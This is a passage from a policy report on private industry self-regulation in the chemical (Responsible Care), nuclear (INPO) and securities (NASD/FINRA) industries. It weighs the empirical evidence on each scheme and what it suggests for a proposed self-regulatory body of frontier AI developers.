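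The two groups otherwise do different work. SiliconANGLE describes members contributing security software and does not mention any review of models before release or any test that members must pass. Fast growth therefore shows little about the appeal of strict standards, as with the undemanding 33/50 programme.

The alliance could still weaken SAFA's label. An open-weight developer outside SAFA could advertise its membership of the alliance instead. As in Harbaugh and colleagues' model, customers who did not know the difference would then learn less from either label. But many of the alliance's members are large technology buyers with the expertise to tell a tested model from an untested one. If banks such as Capital One refused to buy from AI developers without an accredited audit, SAFA's standards would have commercial value that did not depend on prestige.

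## Responsible Care: a chemical industry membership without penalties

The American chemical industry has run Responsible Care, a private scheme much like the planned SAFA, since 1989. Researchers can check what its members did because American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their releases to the government, whether or not they belong to the scheme.

The industry acted because it was losing the public's trust. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. Jennifer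 Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

Canada's chemical industry association started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted the programme in October 1989. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions.

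### What members promised

American members accepted ten principles, such as reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public. They also adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. These covered pollution, process safety, employee health, emergency response, distribution and the safe use of products by customers. The codes did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

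The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so a company got the name by being a member. A company that refused the codes would have lost the association's lobbying and other services as well as the name. Most of the first participants never applied for the name because they were already members when the association adopted Responsible Care.

At first, Responsible Care did not require checks by anyone outside the industry. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in 2000. It had recently begun offering help to slow members, which one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of penalties was partly due to competition law, which often restricts how rivals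 can penalize each other through an industry body.

The association relied on embarrassment instead of penalties. It held thousands of meetings a year, some of them closed sessions of chief executives, where leading companies could see which others were behind and press them to catch up. The association considered this its most effective form of pressure.

### Shared reputation

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King treat an industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that any user can damage. Companies in one industry use similar processes, so an accident at one suggests that others may have the same weakness. Officials and insurers may also penalise a whole industry because they cannot tell its members apart. The US government, for instance, charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps when it could not work out which companies had filled them.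 A disaster makes the problem worse because people then see small accidents as warnings of another large one.

To test this idea, Barnett and King searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They kept 92 that killed or injured someone and did not coincide with other major news about the company. For the five days after each accident, they measured how far the share price of each of 735 companies with chemical operations departed from its usual relationship with the wider market.

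Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the adoption of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After adoption, it was negligible.

Fading memories of Bhopal might explain the later drop, although Barnett and King found no significant effect of the time that had passed. Their comparison of members with non-members is more persuasive. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the association lowered other companies' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. This extra loss disappeared under Responsible Care, even after they controlled for market conditions in each year.

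Barnett and King think openness was responsible. Members gave thousands of plant tours and briefed local officials on the risks, so neighbors learned less from an accident that they did not already know. But Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, and the association also spent millions on advertising. Share prices reflect what investors expected an accident to cost, and that amount could fall because plants had become safer or because the public had become calmer.

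Members gained no special protection, since their shares fell about as much as non-members' when another company had an accident. In terms of club theory, members had produced a benefit they could not withhold from outsiders, so that benefit gave a self-interested company no reason to join.

Some companies may have been willing to pay regardless. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) examined ten years of data from the chemical industry and found evidence that companies took part to maintain a programme that helped the whole industry, rather than for benefits that only participants received. This makes sense for a company as large as DuPont, which bears so much of the damage to the industry's reputation that it may gain from repairing it even if others contribute nothing. The leading AI developers are few and well known, so some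 may be in a similar position. Large chemical companies also buy from smaller ones and could press them to join, though Barnett and King found only anecdotal evidence of this.

King and Lenox describe a danger in organising around reputation. A chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly when other people notice and object, so its trade association can help it by changing their opinions without changing the plants. A fishing community can't protect itself this way, because if it overfishes it will run out of fish whatever its reputation.

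### Who belonged

King and Lenox compared the companies that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 with the rest of the industry. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and to specialise more in chemicals. They tended to pollute more than comparable companies and to work in dirtier parts of the industry.

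Adverse selection is a doubtful explanation for why the founding members were dirtier than nonmembers, because they joined the trade association before it had a label to attract them. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence of whether the label attracted dirty companies. They were also dirtier than the companies that stayed out, but the difference was smaller and the number of members in the sample rose only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving. They add that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their releases more carefully.

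Lenox and Nash looked for adverse selection across four trade association programmes in 2003. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, draws on that work and treats adverse selection as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding and moral hazard (here, shirking by companies that have already joined). All three are harder to prevent when one company's failure harms the whole industry.

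### Whether members polluted less

Companies choose whether to belong, so simply comparing members with non-members can mislead. The programme will look worse than it is if companies join because they struggle to reduce pollution and want help, and better than it is if the companies that join were going to clean up anyway.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They first adjusted for measurable differences, including size, public visibility and existing pollution. After this adjustment, members improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year. This difference was statistically significant but small, since the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4 points.

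They then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between companies, measured or not. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, this method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore do not claim that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did not speed up improvement.

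The industry as a whole cut its toxic releases by nearly half during these years. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined. If so, it improved conduct mainly among non-members. That explanation fits poorly with the share prices, since investors did not treat non-members as more exposed than members when an accident happened elsewhere.

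*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, criticises the data behind these results. King and Lenox estimated yearly changes in a plant's size partly from figures that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also dealt with the choice to join differently, by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting the programme's codes then costs Dow less. Dow becomes more likely to join, and its Louisiana plant may become a member's plant although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Economists call such a reason an instrument. For companies with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to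 the association before Responsible Care existed.

The method assumes that Dow learns nothing in New Jersey that would help it in Louisiana. If it did learn something, the Louisiana plant would become cleaner for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, and the results would make the programme look better than it was. Earlier membership of the association is a less convincing instrument, because companies that joined long ago may also have older and dirtier plants.

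In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did no better on average than comparable plants owned by non-members. In several estimates, their toxic air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher. A small group of plants did improve because of the programme, but a much larger group got worse. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Plants in that sample cut their pollution by about 4% a year, so membership would have cancelled roughly four years of progress. The estimate changed so much between versions that its exact size is doubtful.

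The two research teams disagree about whether membership made pollution worse, but neither found that it reduced pollution on average. King and Lenox explain that membership could have done harm because outsiders find it harder to pick out the bad companies when every company follows the same code on paper, and a company under less pressure may make less effort. After an accident, membership also gives a company evidence that it was following accepted practice.

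These studies measure routine releases, whereas the disaster that prompted the programme was an accident. A company could improve its emergency planning and process safety without reducing those releases, so the pollution results are an imperfect guide to standards meant to prevent rare disasters. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran study accidents separately, counting those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

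### Outside auditors

The association introduced its first check, a voluntary peer review, in 1996. Reviewers looked at whether a company had suitable management systems but did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law. In 2002 the association announced that it would require members to be certified by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013). Members must renew their certificates every three years.

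The change came partly because the law had come to require much of what the programme asked for. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in the original programme in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Members that had adopted all the practices had no further way to stand out, and some began to distance themselves from the label.

Barnett and King write that the programme's leadership changed partly because of articles suggesting that the programme had not reduced pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some members. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the programme's improvement. Reputation seems to have influenced the association itself, but only after outsiders with access to compulsory pollution reports had shown that the label meant little.

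Meanwhile, the programme had continued to receive honours. When Lenox's criticism reached the press in 2002, the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. It also pointed out that the Johannesburg World Summit on Sustainable Development had just recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox thought the industry's progress came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

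In a preliminary draft covering 4,169 plants from 1996 to 2010, Vidovic and colleagues tested whether certification reduced emissions. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. In their simplest comparison, average yearly air emissions per plant fell from about 150,000 pounds to about 100,000 among members, and from 64,000 to 48,000 among the others. The gap between the groups narrowed by a statistically significant 31,000 pounds or so. With controls for differences between plants, the estimated reduction from certification was about 49,000 pounds.

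In percentage terms, however, members' emissions fell no faster than non-members'. Most of the apparent benefit in the simple comparison arises because members started with higher emissions per plant. Non-members cut their emissions by a quarter. If members had done the same, they would have cut about 37,000 pounds per plant, compared with 16,000 for non-members, and the gap would have narrowed by 21,000 pounds even if auditing had no effect. That is about two thirds of the narrowing that Vidovic and colleagues found.

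The sample may also make certification look more effective than it was. After 2005, Vidovic and colleagues counted a company as a member only if it had obtained a certificate, so a company that left to avoid the auditors dropped out of the comparison. The association also required members to publish environmental information, so the study cannot separate the effect of publication from that of the audits.

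A weak effect would not be surprising, because the auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and is making progress, but do not hold it to a particular level of emissions. The audit can stop a company from neglecting the paperwork, but a company with modest goals can still pass. Vidovic and colleagues did find larger reductions in pounds in 2008–2010 than in 2005. The audits may have needed time to work, but the recession of those years may also have affected large emitters more than small ones.

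### The industry's own figures

The American Chemistry Council publishes its members' results each year. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that sulphur oxide emissions had fallen by 45% since 2017 and nitrogen oxide emissions by 19%. Hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2%, which the council called minimal because 14% more facilities were reporting them. The 2025 edition reported a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. According to both editions, auditors visit nearly 1,200 member facilities.

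These figures show the direction of members' emissions, but not whether membership contributed to it. They begin twelve years after certification did and include no comparison with other chemical companies. The council also changed its measures for sulphur and nitrogen oxides between the editions. The 2025 figures for these gases are for emissions intensity, which normally means emissions per unit of output and can fall while total emissions rise.

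Even with figures for non-members, a comparison would have to account for differences between the two groups. Between 1990 and 2000, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among other companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no benefit from joining when they compared similar plants in the same data, but the association could still have presented the raw figures as a success.

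## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: private grades among peers

Responsible Care's leaders tried to embarrass slow members in closed meetings, but at first they had only each company's self-assessment to use. American nuclear utilities had set up a stronger version of the same idea ten years earlier, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country, grades each one, and reveals the grades to the utilities' chief executives in front of one another, but not to the public. A good grade therefore brings peer prestige, the regard of others who run nuclear plants, rather than the public recognition that Hassabis had in mind for a Frontier Lab.

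### Why the utilities depended on each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict new government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO two months later, in December.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the main account of what followed, drawing on more than 100 interviews. Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The utilities already shared some financial risk, because a 1975 law made every operator help pay for a major accident at any operator's plant (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). But they would owe the money only after an accident, and the obligation did not lead them to police one another.

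After Three Mile Island, the public and regulators turned against the whole industry, including utilities that ran their plants well. Profits suffered and expansion slowed. Rees calls the utilities "hostages" because one could run its own reactors perfectly and still be ruined by an accident at another's. He writes that the industry united partly against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

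A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence damaging to both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed them to settle before more came out. King and Lenox warned of the same danger in the chemical industry.

### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

The fullest public description of the process is in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The chapter examined INPO as a model for offshore drilling. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

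A team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. A third work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing their report. They watch operators in simulator exercises and examine maintenance, engineering, training and how the plant corrects its faults.

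Inspectors need to know as much as the people they inspect, so INPO matches industry salaries. Utilities fund INPO according to how many reactors they own, and its 2010 budget was $99 million. INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, as Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. According to the oil spill commission, about 40% of sites got a 1, 40–50% got a 2, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A grade of 5 is supposed to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

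INPO holds a conference for chief executives, usually in November. There, INPO's president takes the heads of the utilities into a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Those with poor grades usually describe what they are doing to improve, and others may offer to lend staff. One chief executive said the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer."

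At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared this to winning an Academy Award. At the rates above, about 26 of the 66 sites would have won, so the honour was not especially rare, but the executives already knew who had missed it. Because they run nuclear plants, they also knew what the grade measured, so the public confusion about labels that Harbaugh and colleagues describe hardly arises among them.

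### The insurer and the regulator

Utilities have a financial reason, as well as prestige, to care about their grades. They insure their plants against damage, decontamination costs and interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL charges lower premiums to sites with the best INPO grades.

NEIL also expects its customers to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would arrange equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling the utility's cover. No utility had left by the time the oil spill commission reported. Membership is legally voluntary, but the insurance makes it very hard to refuse, so INPO's full membership is poor evidence that prestige persuades companies to join.

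Insurance alone had not prevented the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The operators already had liability insurance from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. Trout grants that nobody can know how many accidents would have happened without that insurance, but he suspects that a mutual does more to prevent losses because its owners pay for one another's carelessness.

Utilities face pressure not only from the insurer but also from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. Trout cites research suggesting that self-regulation in the industry lasts partly because utilities fear heavier government regulation without it.

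### Peach Bottom

The inspections, the private grades and the insurer's access to INPO's findings were already in place when problems developed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Its operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company, resisted its peers for years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

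In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and warned the company's two most senior executives. Many of the faults had appeared in earlier inspections. INPO returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low", and managers responded defensively. In April 1986 he met the executives privately after an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction.

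The government was also losing patience. In June 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $200,000 over a series of operator errors, and a senior official wrote to the chief executive. The commission's chairman met him privately in November. INPO inspected again that autumn, saw some improvement, and raised the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down, more than two years after INPO's warning of December 1984 and over a year after the first grade of 5. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

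*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but Pate's letter gives a different cause. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers found operators misbehaving on duty and told managers, then told the NRC when nothing changed. The NRC acted on reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Staff later described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. INPO had identified the poor supervision that allowed this misconduct, but whistleblowers and a regulator with legal powers stopped it.

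INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel, and blamed the plant's staff rather than its head office. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that any improvements were unlikely to last, because the company had not changed how it managed its reactors. INPO gave the plant another 5 after inspecting it in September.

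His letter of January 1988 called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but blamed senior management for letting it develop. The operators had lost their jobs, he wrote, while nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. He provided a copy for every director and asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

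Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January. He resigned on 3 February, after the criticisms had become public, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. James Everett, still chief executive, signed the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) on 12 February. Joseph Paquette later replaced him. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO got the top two executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. "Leaking" seems the wrong word, since Pate asked the company to hand over the letter.

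The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the closure had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history.

The case built INPO's reputation within the industry, where people concluded that it had "a great deal of clout". But the company had tolerated two years of private disapproval while the plant was running. It yielded when it was losing money and needed the NRC's permission to restart, so INPO's opinion probably mattered mainly because the regulator would read it. One case also cannot show how often private pressure works, since outsiders are much more likely to hear about a failure as bad as Peach Bottom than about a plant that quietly improved after a poor grade.

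### Performance since the accident

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and none has had another accident like Three Mile Island. The oil spill commission reported that the industry had significantly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and that "collective radiation accident rates" had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. That phrase probably refers to workers' combined radiation doses, which INPO tracks. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's influence and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

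These trends are consistent with INPO having had a large effect, but they don't show how much of the improvement it caused. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group. Other changes may also have contributed. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, and NEIL began rewarding good grades with cheaper insurance. From the late 1990s, specialist companies bought many reactors from local utilities, and where states stopped regulating electricity prices, owners could earn more by keeping a plant running.

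Avoiding shutdowns also saves money. Jeff Place, an executive at INPO, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was just under $1 million per reactor. Preventing one shutdown per reactor every ten years or so would have covered the fees, though not the cost of the repairs and training that INPO recommended. Utilities might therefore have made many of the same improvements even if they didn't care what their peers thought.

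### The argument over secrecy

Because INPO keeps its grades private, outside researchers cannot check whether plants with poor grades go on to have more trouble, and people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has sometimes faulted both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting plants rigorously and sceptically enough. It has also asked whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial. Publishing the grades would help outsiders judge whether these criticisms are fair.

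The main argument for keeping grades private is that people speak more freely. An operator who admits a near miss to a visiting colleague can expect advice. If the admission might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would probably tell the operator to say as little as possible. INPO shares the lessons of its inspections through a private website, but removes the plant's name. Utilities would also have a stronger motive to lobby for generous grades if customers and investors could see them.

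The reply is persuasive for ordinary mistakes, but Peach Bottom is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Confidentiality did not make the company's managers candid. When Pate asked to see the records of their internal investigation, the chief operating officer resisted, and INPO then discovered that the misconduct was worse than managers had admitted. A system of private grades needs an outsider who can act on bad news. INPO's findings are secret from the public, but they reach an insurer and, in serious cases, a regulator, both of which have power over a plant.

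### Whether AI developers could copy it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on domestic AI safety have mostly drawn lessons from nuclear regulation, liability law and incident reporting. Trout instead looks at INPO, and argues that AI developers are also hostages of one another, because a catastrophe caused by one could destroy public trust in all of them and set the technology back by a generation. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, so he has an interest in the idea, although he says the company did not fund the research.

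INPO had to bring together only 26 chief executives, and a group of frontier AI developers would have even fewer. But INPO included every company that ran a commercial reactor in the country, because nobody could operate one without a licence. SAFA's planners, by contrast, expected to start without some developers, and an accident at a company outside the group could damage the members just as badly as an accident at one of their own.

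Rivalry is a much greater obstacle. In 1979 a typical utility was the only seller of electricity in its area, and state regulators set its prices. It could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing a customer. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and Trout expects a strong temptation to cut corners, since a careless developer gets the sales while the others share the damage to the industry's reputation.

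Competition would also complicate inspections, because much of an INPO team comes from other companies. The oil spill commission met the same difficulty when it considered an INPO for offshore drilling. Michael Bromwich, then in charge of regulating the industry, warned that companies might not want inspectors to see confidential technology. An AI laboratory would have similar fears about its training methods. A body for AI could employ all its own inspectors, but their salaries would cost a lot, and it would lose some of the contact between peers that spreads good practice at INPO.

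The nuclear industry had also just seen the danger at Three Mile Island. When Trout wrote in December 2025, no AI accident on that scale had occurred, and developers could reasonably disagree about how likely one was and who would suffer from it. A company might even hope to gain from a rival's disaster if it expected customers to blame only the rival. Trout thinks sharing information would help even if every developer cared only about the public good. When many developers act separately, a disaster can follow if just one of them wrongly believes its system is safe and releases it.

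Peers can grade one another only if they agree on what good work looks like. American reactors use a small number of known designs at fixed sites, so an experienced operator can walk into another company's control room and recognise bad practice. AI systems change every few months, and Trout emphasises that the science of testing and controlling them is young. Safety work also would not always pay for itself for AI developers. Preventing a shutdown keeps a reactor earning, whereas extra testing before a release usually delays a developer's income, although making products more reliable may recover some of it.

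INPO is now having trouble attracting newcomers in its own industry. Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for such reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that newcomers question any cost that does not directly add to their profits and have not yet seen the gains in reliability that INPO can bring.

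These start-ups resemble AI developers more closely than the utilities of 1979 do, since they have novel designs and no shared memory of an accident. Their hesitation suggests that companies care little about the regard of an established profession if they do not yet feel part of it. That hesitation may not last. Oklo, which Sam Altman of OpenAI backs, hopes to join the supplier programme, and TerraPower has joined INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. Most of the others are years away from producing electricity, and insurers may require them to follow INPO's practices once they do.

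The NRC plans to inspect plants less. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and says that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Even if that is true for INPO's member utilities, it gives no assurance about companies that stay out. A government that reduced its own testing of AI models because developers had formed a body like SAFA would run the same risk with developers that did not join.

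Trout doubts that developers would build anything like INPO on their own. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be a start, but that it has "a very long way to go". Suspicion between competitors, differing beliefs about the risks and competition law all stand in the way. He therefore proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. The mutual could inspect its members and charge careless ones higher premiums, and he thinks government backing would protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust claims.

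The law would have to stop the largest companies from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, which Trout expects they would otherwise do. Insurers would also have to price a risk with almost no history of losses. They have done this fairly well for nuclear accidents, which they could at least imagine in advance, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 caught them unprepared. Because the law would require insurance, developers would have to join the mutual or find another insurer, whether or not they valued their rivals' good opinion.

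## Wall Street's self-regulator: from voluntary membership to a legal requirement

Almost all American brokerage firms have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whether or not they value its good opinion. FINRA is the private self-regulator that Hassabis named as his model. Membership in its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), was voluntary for 44 years, so NASD had to attract firms with prestige and money. Its early history gives some idea of how well each worked.

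### What FINRA does

FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. FINRA also collects fines, which it spends on particular projects. In 2025 it spent $27.7 million of this money on better tools for examinations, investigations and discipline, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

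The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises FINRA. U.S. Congress (1938) set up the basic arrangement in the Maloney Act, which let brokers form an association and register it with the SEC. The association had to accept almost any broker without a serious disciplinary record and give members a fair say in choosing its officers and rules. It also had to expel, suspend, fine or censure members that broke the rules. It could not fix prices or commissions.

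The Act gave the SEC a say in most of what the association did. Members could appeal to the SEC against a penalty, which was suspended until the SEC decided. The SEC could block new rules, strike down existing ones, remove officers who wilfully failed to enforce them, and cancel the association's registration. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, said that government would "keep the shot gun so to speak, behind the door, loaded, well oiled".

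### Wholesale prices for members only

*The Maloney Act Experiment* (Hed-Hofmann, 1965) quotes Douglas's remark and names "profit and prestige" as the two incentives to join. The profit came from a single clause that let the association forbid its members to give outside brokers better terms than the general public, while members remained free to offer one another discounts. Members therefore bought at wholesale prices while outsiders paid retail, which the SEC Historical Society calls "government-sanctioned cartelization".

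An invented example shows why this could matter more than prestige. A small dealer buys 50,000 bonds a year from other dealers at $98 each and sells them to the public at $100, earning $100,000. Joining the association would cost it $30,000 a year in fees and extra work, and the prestige of membership would bring in business worth $5,000. If outsiders can still buy at the wholesale price, the dealer won't join.

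Now suppose all its suppliers are members and apply the exclusion rule. As an outsider, the dealer would have to buy bonds at $100 and sell them at $100, so it would make no profit. It joins to keep its $100,000, and would do so even if membership carried no prestige.

In the joining condition, the exclusion counts as a club benefit, *B*, and it grows with the membership. If members supply a share *m* of the dealer's bonds, staying out costs it *m* × $100,000. It joins when

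100,000*m* + 5,000 > 30,000

which means when members supply more than 25% of its bonds. Beyond that point, every new member makes it more expensive for the remaining dealers to stay out. Prestige tends to weaken as membership grows, but it can help a scheme get started. If prestige were worth $15,000 instead of $5,000, the dealer would join once members supplied 15% of its bonds. The NASD also had a head start, since it grew out of a trade group that already had 1,617 members in 1936.

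The discount did not attract every broker. Hed-Hofmann explains that it was valuable mainly in underwriting, where firms buy newly issued securities and resell them. A broker that did no underwriting had little to gain. In 1962, about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered brokers and dealers were members, and roughly 1,000 were not.

The discount also limited how strict the NASD could be, because a member could leave if the rules cost it more than the discount was worth. The New York Stock Exchange had more power over its members, who would lose the right to trade there if they left.

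### How the NASD lost its prestige

The NASD began with a better reputation than the New York Stock Exchange, which was recovering from a scandal involving its former president, Richard Whitney. By 1965 the positions had reversed. Hed-Hofmann reports that every member of the exchange advertised its membership, whereas the NASD restricted its members from advertising theirs. One reason was that the NASD set no minimum standard of capital, knowledge or experience, so advertising might mislead the public into thinking that membership guaranteed something. The larger firms weren't eager to mention their NASD membership in any case.

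In 1942 the NASD proposed a minimum capital requirement, partly to weed out less reputable firms, but the SEC rejected it because the Maloney Act required the association to be open. Members therefore ranged from Merrill Lynch to one-man offices. A single insolvent firm, or a "boiler room" that used high-pressure sales tactics, could harm the reputation of hundreds of others.

Yet about 82% of registered brokers and dealers belonged in 1962, when membership carried so little prestige that large firms did not advertise it. The trade discount is the most likely reason so many belonged. Hed-Hofmann also points out that the industry accepted self-regulation because it expected the government to step in otherwise. That fear helps explain why brokers as a group supported the NASD, but it explains less well why each firm joined, since one small firm's absence would hardly have prompted Congress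 to act.

### From voluntary to compulsory membership

For years the NASD relied on unpaid committees of brokers. It did not have full-time examiners in every district until 1962, and in 1963 an SEC study criticised its lack of professional management. The NASD appointed its first paid president in 1964.

The same year, Congress passed the *Securities Acts Amendments of 1964* to improve the qualification and discipline of brokers. SEC staff then began to supervise non-members directly, under a programme called SECO ("SEC Only"). Brokers could still refuse to join the NASD, but they could no longer avoid supervision by doing so.

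This reduced the prestige needed to persuade a dealer to join. Suppose that SEC supervision costs the dealer in the example $26,000 a year, compared with $30,000 for NASD membership. Joining now costs only $4,000 more than staying out, so prestige worth $5,000 is enough to persuade the dealer even without the trade discount. That $5,000 was not enough on its own when the dealer could stay out and face no supervision.

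In practice, hundreds of firms preferred to be supervised by the SEC, which still oversaw 600 of them when Congress ended that choice with *Public Law 98-38* (1983). The law barred registered brokers from trading most securities unless they belonged to a registered association or traded only on an exchange of which they were members. The SEC (1984) had worked with the NASD to get the law passed. It had a practical reason to hand over the inspections: its staff had shrunk by 3% in two years while its enforcement cases had risen by 37%.

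According to *A Practitioner's Guide for Entrance to Nasd Membership*, nearly every broker that did business with the public was an NASD member by 1985. The SEC has since narrowed the membership exemption for firms that trade only on exchanges, as Global Trading's *SEC amends broker-dealer exemption from national securities association membership* reports.

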